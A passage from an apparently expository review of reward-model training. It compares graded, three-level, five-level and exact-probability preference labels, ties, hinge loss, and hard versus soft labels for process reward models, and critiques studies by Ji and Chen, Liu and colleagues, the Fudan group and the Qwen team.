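Ji and Chen's second method combines people's judgements into graded labels. All 50 personal reward models vote on each pair, and the average vote, rescaled to between 0 and 1, becomes the label for training a new reward model. They compared this with a majority vote, which gives a 26 to 24 split the same hard label as a unanimous decision. Graded labels led to better performance on all three games.

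Both versions use the same voters, so this comparison isolates the effect of the label well. It supports graded labels in general, not specifically a flat 0.5 inside a band, because lopsided votes also received intermediate labels. The votes came from models of people, so they include any errors those models made.

A single reward model trained on everyone's original data did better than graded voting on Bowling, but worse on the two more complex games. Ji and Chen think differences between people's biases produced conflicting labels for similar behaviour. Personal models keep each person's ratings separate until the vote, and this separation may matter as much as the soft labels the vote produces.

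## Experiments with reward models for language models

Most of the evidence on soft labels in reward models for language models comes from three studies, none of which had people mark the close cases. One study took its intermediate labels from a large reward model, another from an average of ten reward models, and the third from how often a language model went on to solve a maths problem. The results therefore apply only indirectly to an ambiguity band that human judges define.

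### Labels from a larger reward model

Liu and colleagues trained small reward models on the same set of response pairs, using labels of different precision. They took about 77,000 pairs from a public dataset and scored the responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. After the rescaling described earlier, they treated each of the large model's probabilities as the share of a population that prefers one response, and drew labels at random from that population.

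The table shows the labels for a pair with a score gap of 4, which corresponds to a 65% preference for the better response.

| Label type | Labels this pair can receive | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 (65% of the time) or 0 (35%) | 0.228 |
| Three-level | 1 (30%) or 0.5 (70%) | 0.053 |
| Five-level | 0.8 (50%) or 0.5 (50%) | 0.023 |
| Exact probability | 0.65 | 0 |

Every row averages 0.65, so all four label types meet the condition that labels be right on average.

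The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model five times each on each label type. They measured how often each model ranked pairs correctly on 1,024 held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, which draws its pairs from other sources.

| Labels | Llama: held-out | Llama: RewardBench | Gemma: held-out | Gemma: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
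| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three-level | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five-level | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Switching from binary to three-level labels added about 3.5 points on RewardBench for both models. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1 point for these two label types, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. On the held-out pairs, the same change added 0.3 points for Llama and 0.1 for Gemma, which is within the variation between runs.

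Adding the single label 0.5 produced most of the benefit, accounting for 66% of Llama's total improvement on RewardBench and 75% of Gemma's. The variances suggest a similar pattern, since allowing a half label removes 77% of the variance for the pair in the example. A designer who can offer annotators a tie button but not a finer scale might therefore get most of the gain, if the ties are right on average.

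### How noisy the binary labels were

The size of the gain depends on how often the binary labels favoured the worse response. If the large model gives the better response probability z, a binary label favours the worse one with probability 1 − z. A three-level label is a tie twice as often, with probability 2(1 − z). Liu and colleagues chose their rescaling to make about half of the three-level labels ties, which means about a quarter of the binary labels must have contradicted the large model's ranking.

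A three-level label never does this, because when z is above 0.5 it can only be 0.5 or 1.

A quarter is roughly the share of reversed labels that human annotators produce. Two judges from a population with this rate would agree on between 62.5% and 75% of pairs, depending on how the close pairs are distributed. Crowd workers and researchers agreed at similar rates in the study by Bai and colleagues and in the InstructGPT study.

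Two details of the set-up probably favoured the finer labels. First, the researchers chose the learning rate and other training settings that worked best with exact probabilities, then used them for every label type. Second, the large model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. Finer labels convey its judgements with less noise, and the test was a benchmark on which those judgements were unusually good. Ties from ordinary annotators would not reflect the same expertise.

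It is less clear why the noise mattered on RewardBench but not on the held-out pairs. With about 76,000 training pairs, random errors should mostly cancel out for kinds of response that are common in the dataset. RewardBench includes less familiar responses, so a model may have to rely on patterns learned from only a few noisy examples. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Replacing decided pairs with ties

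In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the size of the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama: held-out | Llama: RewardBench | Gemma: held-out | Gemma: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
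| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Every mixture with ties improved accuracy on held-out pairs, by 0.4 to 1.2 points for Llama and by 1.1 to 1.7 points for Gemma. On RewardBench, the best share of ties was 75% for Llama and 25% for Gemma, but both models did slightly worse with 50% ties than with none.

The large RewardBench gain from the first experiment did not recur here, probably because the hard labels were better. The researchers appear to have drawn them with the three-level procedure, which would mean that every decided pair favoured the response that the large model preferred, and that half labels had no reversed labels to replace. Llama scored about the same on RewardBench with 32,768 of these clean hard labels (76.6%) as with more than twice as many noisy ones (76.7%), and Gemma scored slightly higher with the clean ones.

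Each tie replaced a correctly labelled decided pair, so if the decided pairs were useful, the ties must have been too. Liu and colleagues argue that training on only the remaining decided pairs would have given worse results than training on the full set without ties, because there would be fewer pairs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training on the smaller sets of decided pairs alone. If 8,192 decided pairs were enough to reach 77% on RewardBench, the 24,576 ties may have added nothing.

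Comparing the two experiments supports keeping the data. The 50% mixture has about the same proportion of ties as the three-level labels in the first experiment, but less than half as many pairs. With the full dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 4.7 points higher for Llama and 3.0 points higher for Gemma. The larger dataset therefore improved accuracy about as much as switching from binary to three-level labels did.

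The runs with only ties failed, as expected from the loss function. Gemma scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Llama scored 34.3%. RewardBench counts a pair as correct only if the better response scores strictly higher. If the held-out test used the same rule, a model that often gave both responses exactly the same score would fall below 50% without learning to prefer worse responses. A set with 75% ties still trained a good reward model, so performance dropped abruptly between 75% and 100% ties.

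### Good rankings with bad probabilities

Accuracy only measures whether the better response scores higher. To see whether a reward model's probabilities are right, Liu and colleagues calculated its cross-entropy loss against the large model's probabilities. In the first experiment, the label type made almost no difference to this loss, which agrees with their theory. The loss for Llama was 0.5736 with binary labels and 0.5711 with exact probabilities, and the spread for Gemma was even smaller.

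The share of ties had a much larger effect on Gemma's loss.

| Share of ties | Gemma's loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 0.603 |
| 50% | 0.578 |
| 75% | 0.612 |
| 100% | 0.693 |

Without ties, Gemma ranked 93.6% of the held-out pairs correctly, but its loss was 6.48, more than nine times the 0.693 of a model that gives each response a 50% chance of being better. When a model is almost certain which response is better, its loss on a pair is roughly the gap between the two responses' scores multiplied by the share of people who prefer the other response. With an average share of a quarter, a loss of 6.48 requires gaps of about 25, where the model's predicted probability is indistinguishable from 100%.

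The loss was lowest with 50% ties, which is about how often the three-level procedure produces them. At that share, the labels are approximately right on average. With fewer ties, the decided pairs exaggerate the gaps between responses, and with more, the half labels compress them. Removing most ties from a dataset, or adding many artificial ones, is therefore likely to make the reward model's probabilities wrong even if its accuracy doesn't fall.

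The corresponding losses for Llama are hard to interpret. With 25% and 50% ties, they were 0.33 and 0.42, well below the 0.57 that Llama reached when it trained directly on the large model's probabilities. The researchers probably measured them against different labels.

### The same labels with a hinge loss

Liu and colleagues also repeated the first experiment for Llama with a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the score gap reaches a set margin C:

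L = y × max(0, C − d) + (1 − y) × max(0, C + d)

They tried four margins and used C = 2. Between d = −2 and d = 2, the slope of this loss is 1 − 2y. For any label above 0.5 the slope is negative, so training widens the gap to 2 whether the label is 0.6 or 1. For a label of 0.5 the slope is zero, so the pair has no effect unless the gap exceeds 2.

Using three-level labels with this loss is therefore nearly the same as dropping the ties. Accuracy on RewardBench was 75.8% with binary labels and 76.2% with three-level labels, a difference well within the variation between runs. It was 76.6% with five-level labels and 78.0% with exact probabilities.

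With cross-entropy, the same change from binary to three-level labels added 3.5 points. The change removes the reversed hard labels with either loss, but half labels pull two close scores together only with cross-entropy. This suggests that the pull caused much of the gain, which supports keeping close pairs instead of dropping them. The evidence is indirect, however. The hinge loss did worse with every label type, and the researchers attribute this partly to tuning the margin only coarsely.

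### Training on close pairs alone

The Fudan group studied human labels, though it used reward models to decide which ones to soften. In their first report, Wang and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training set by preference strength and split it into ten equal parts of about 15,000 pairs each. They trained a separate reward model on each part and tested all ten models on the same validation set.

Models trained on the two slices with the lowest preference strengths did worse than guessing. Models trained on the next two, where the strength was close to zero, scored about 50%. The remaining slices all produced useful reward models, but the model trained on the strongest preferences wasn't the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting.

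Part of this result follows from how Wang and colleagues formed the slices. The strengths came from models that had learned the main patterns in the dataset. The lowest slices therefore contain the pairs whose labels contradict those patterns, and a model trained on them learns the patterns backwards. When the researchers reversed the labels in these slices, models trained on them performed about as well as those trained on normal data. The researchers take this as confirmation that the labels were wrong, but the same thing would happen if a minority of workers had consistent tastes that differed from the majority's.

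A model trained on 15,000 close pairs from the near-zero slices did no better than guessing. It should have done better if the workers' choices on these pairs had followed a consistent rule that also applied to other pairs, so the result supports the view that hard labels on such pairs carry little information.

In the peer-reviewed version, Wang and colleagues come closest to testing an ambiguity band. They softened every label in the slice between 30% and 40% by the same amount and found almost no effect. Adding a margin helped slightly. They report a smoothing parameter of 0.7, but under their printed formula this would turn a label of 1 into 0.3 and reverse the worker's choice, so they probably used a label of 0.7.

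This test was very unlikely to find a benefit. If every pair in the training set has a label of 0.7 instead of 1, the model still learns to score the chosen response higher, but by a smaller gap, and accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Softening the labels of close pairs should help mainly by stopping those pairs from distorting what the model learns from other pairs, and this effect can't be observed when the training data contains only close pairs. A better test would train two models on the whole dataset, with different labels only in the near-zero slices.

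Softening did help on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where the researchers set the parameter to 0.8. It kept the training loss from falling to zero, and the model generalized better to new pairs. These pairs are the least ambiguous in the dataset, so the benefit must come from limiting overconfidence, as in ordinary label smoothing, rather than from representing ambiguity.

### From softened labels to a trained policy

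The Fudan group also used the reward models to train Llama 2 language models with 7 billion parameters. They compared four changes to the reward model: adding a margin equal to the preference strength, flipping the labels of the pairs with the lowest strengths, doing both, and combining soft labels with the margin. They used GPT-4 to compare each resulting language model with one trained using an ordinary reward model, on 100 prompts per test. The table, from Wang and colleagues, gives wins, ties and losses.

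| Change to the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 | 49 / 15 / 36 |
| Flipped labels | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 | 53 / 12 / 35 |
| Flipped labels and margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 67 / 8 / 25 | 52 / 14 / 34 |
| Soft labels and margin | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

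On harmlessness, soft labels with a margin won 69% of comparisons, while a margin alone won 22%. Flipping the suspicious labels without softening any won 66%, and a 3-point difference is negligible with 100 prompts. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore come from correcting labels that were probably wrong, which the soft labels also do.

On helpfulness, soft labels won 24 comparisons and lost 16. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may be concentrated in the pairs about harmful requests, and that learning to be harmless may conflict with learning to be helpful.

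The summaries come from an OpenAI dataset in which about 15% of pairs had a negative strength, compared with 25% in HH-RLHF, so there was less to correct. On Reddit posts, which resemble the training data, soft labels did no better than a margin alone. On news articles, soft labels won 61 comparisons and the margin won 49. This may be a real advantage on unfamiliar text, but the difference is less than two standard errors.

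The soft-label model also improved on two general tests that use an AI judge. It scored 6.32 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.82 for the ordinary model, and won 55.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. Flipping labels gave almost the same results, 6.22 and 55.2%. The soft-label model's answers were 14% longer than the ordinary model's, which may have influenced the judge.

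### Problems with the Fudan comparison

Wang and colleagues report identical win rates in both versions of the paper, but they describe softening the labels of only the pairs with a negative strength in the first version and of every pair in the second. At least one description must be wrong for these results. If the first is accurate, the experiment didn't soften the labels of close pairs with a slightly positive strength.

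The Fudan group also trained the language model without the penalty that developers normally add to keep its outputs close to those of the model it started from. They left the penalty out to make differences between the reward models easier to see. Late in training, the outputs drifted away quickly and erratically with the ordinary reward model and the margin model, but steadily with the other reward models. The penalty would probably have most restrained the language model trained with the ordinary reward model, so the soft-label model's lead on harmlessness might be smaller in normal use.

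The researchers also present the reward models' accuracy over time as evidence that ordinary training fits noise. The ordinary model's validation accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell, while the models with corrected or softened labels stayed stable. With 32 pairs per step, 4,500 steps is close to one full pass through the data, so the decline came when the model was seeing the same pairs again and could memorise them. But the researchers always used the reward model from the end of the first pass for policy training, so this decline can't explain the differences between the language models.

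At its peak, the ordinary model was more accurate than the corrected ones on the original validation labels, but not on labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher peak to noise. But a model can't predict random mistakes in labels it has never seen, so it must have learned a pattern in how the workers chose. This could be a careless habit, such as favoring certain openings, or a real preference that GPT-4 doesn't share. Soft labels from an average of reward models would partly remove either one.

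### Labels for reasoning steps

A third study, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), found that hard labels can be better. It describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Each step is a single item to classify as correct or incorrect.

The team labelled steps automatically. A language model continued the solution eight times from each step. The soft label was the share of these attempts that reached the known answer, and the hard label was 1 if at least one did and 0 if none did.

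These two labels measure different things, as the table of expected labels shows.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average soft label | Average hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the preference studies, softening a hard label moves it towards 0.5. Here, the hard and soft labels can fall on opposite sides of 0.5. For example, a step from which one attempt in eight succeeds has a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.125. The hard label records whether the model can solve the problem from that step at all, while the soft label estimates how likely it is to do so.

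The team first trained models with 7 billion parameters on solutions to about 500,000 problems. They tested how well each reward model chose the best of eight solutions, averaging the results over seven sets of maths problems, and how well it found the first mistake in a solution, using the ProcessBench test.

| Reward model trained on | Best of eight: correct answers | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
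| Hard labels from attempts | 65.5% | 40.2 |
| Soft labels from attempts | 64.4% | 40.2 |
| Hard labels from people | 64.9% | 56.5 |

None of the three beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which was correct 66.2% of the time. Hard labels from attempts did better than soft ones on five of the seven problem sets and equally well on the other two. On ProcessBench, the choice between hard and soft labels made no difference.

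The small advantage in choosing solutions may come from the team's decision to multiply the scores of all the steps. If a model has learned that each of ten correct steps gives an 80% chance of finishing, the product is 0.11, so a long correct solution scores far below a short one. A model trained on hard labels would score each of these steps near 1, so multiplying would lower the total much less. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that, for labels based on attempts, using only the last step's score worked much better than multiplying.

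### Hard labels after filtering

The team then built a larger dataset of three million solutions and removed the unreliable ones. A language model with 72 billion parameters judged every step of each solution. The team kept a solution only if this judge and the eight attempts agreed on where the first mistake was, which left 1.5 million.

Before filtering, soft and hard labels performed about equally well. Filtering improved results for both kinds of label, but hard labels then did substantially better on both tests. The product of scores can't explain the difference on ProcessBench, because that test measures whether a model finds the position of a mistake and doesn't use a combined score.

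Zhang, Zheng and colleagues offer two reasons. First, whether a step is correct is a matter of fact, so a soft label that reflects what might happen later adds noise, and many entirely correct steps receive labels below 1. Second, eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 50%, the soft label has a standard deviation of 0.18. They think other errors in the data hid the difference before filtering.

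Their first reason also explains why filtering changed the result. Suppose three of eight attempts from a step succeed. The step might be correct but part of a hard problem, or it might contain a mistake that the model sometimes recovers from. Without other information, an intermediate label is reasonable. Once a separate judge has also rated the step correct, the label should be 1, and a label of 0.375 trains the reward model to score a correct step too low.

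The team also changed the loss function, using cross-entropy on hard labels and squared error on soft labels, so some of the difference in results could come from the loss. Training with cross-entropy on both would have separated the two effects.

This result is evidence against using a model's uncertainty as a soft label when the item has a definite answer and a better check is available. It applies less to two responses that people find equally good, because a label of 1 would be wrong for such a pair however carefully it was checked.

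The team also tested different thresholds for hard labels. Using the three million unfiltered solutions, they raised the share of successful attempts a step needed to count as correct from 1/8 to 7/8. Both test results worsened as the threshold rose, and the best rule was to accept any step from which at least one attempt succeeded. A threshold of one half, the obvious choice for a label between 0 and 1, would have marked many correct steps in difficult problems as mistakes. An ambiguity band around one half would also have been misplaced, because the uncertain cases in this dataset were the steps from which few attempts succeeded.
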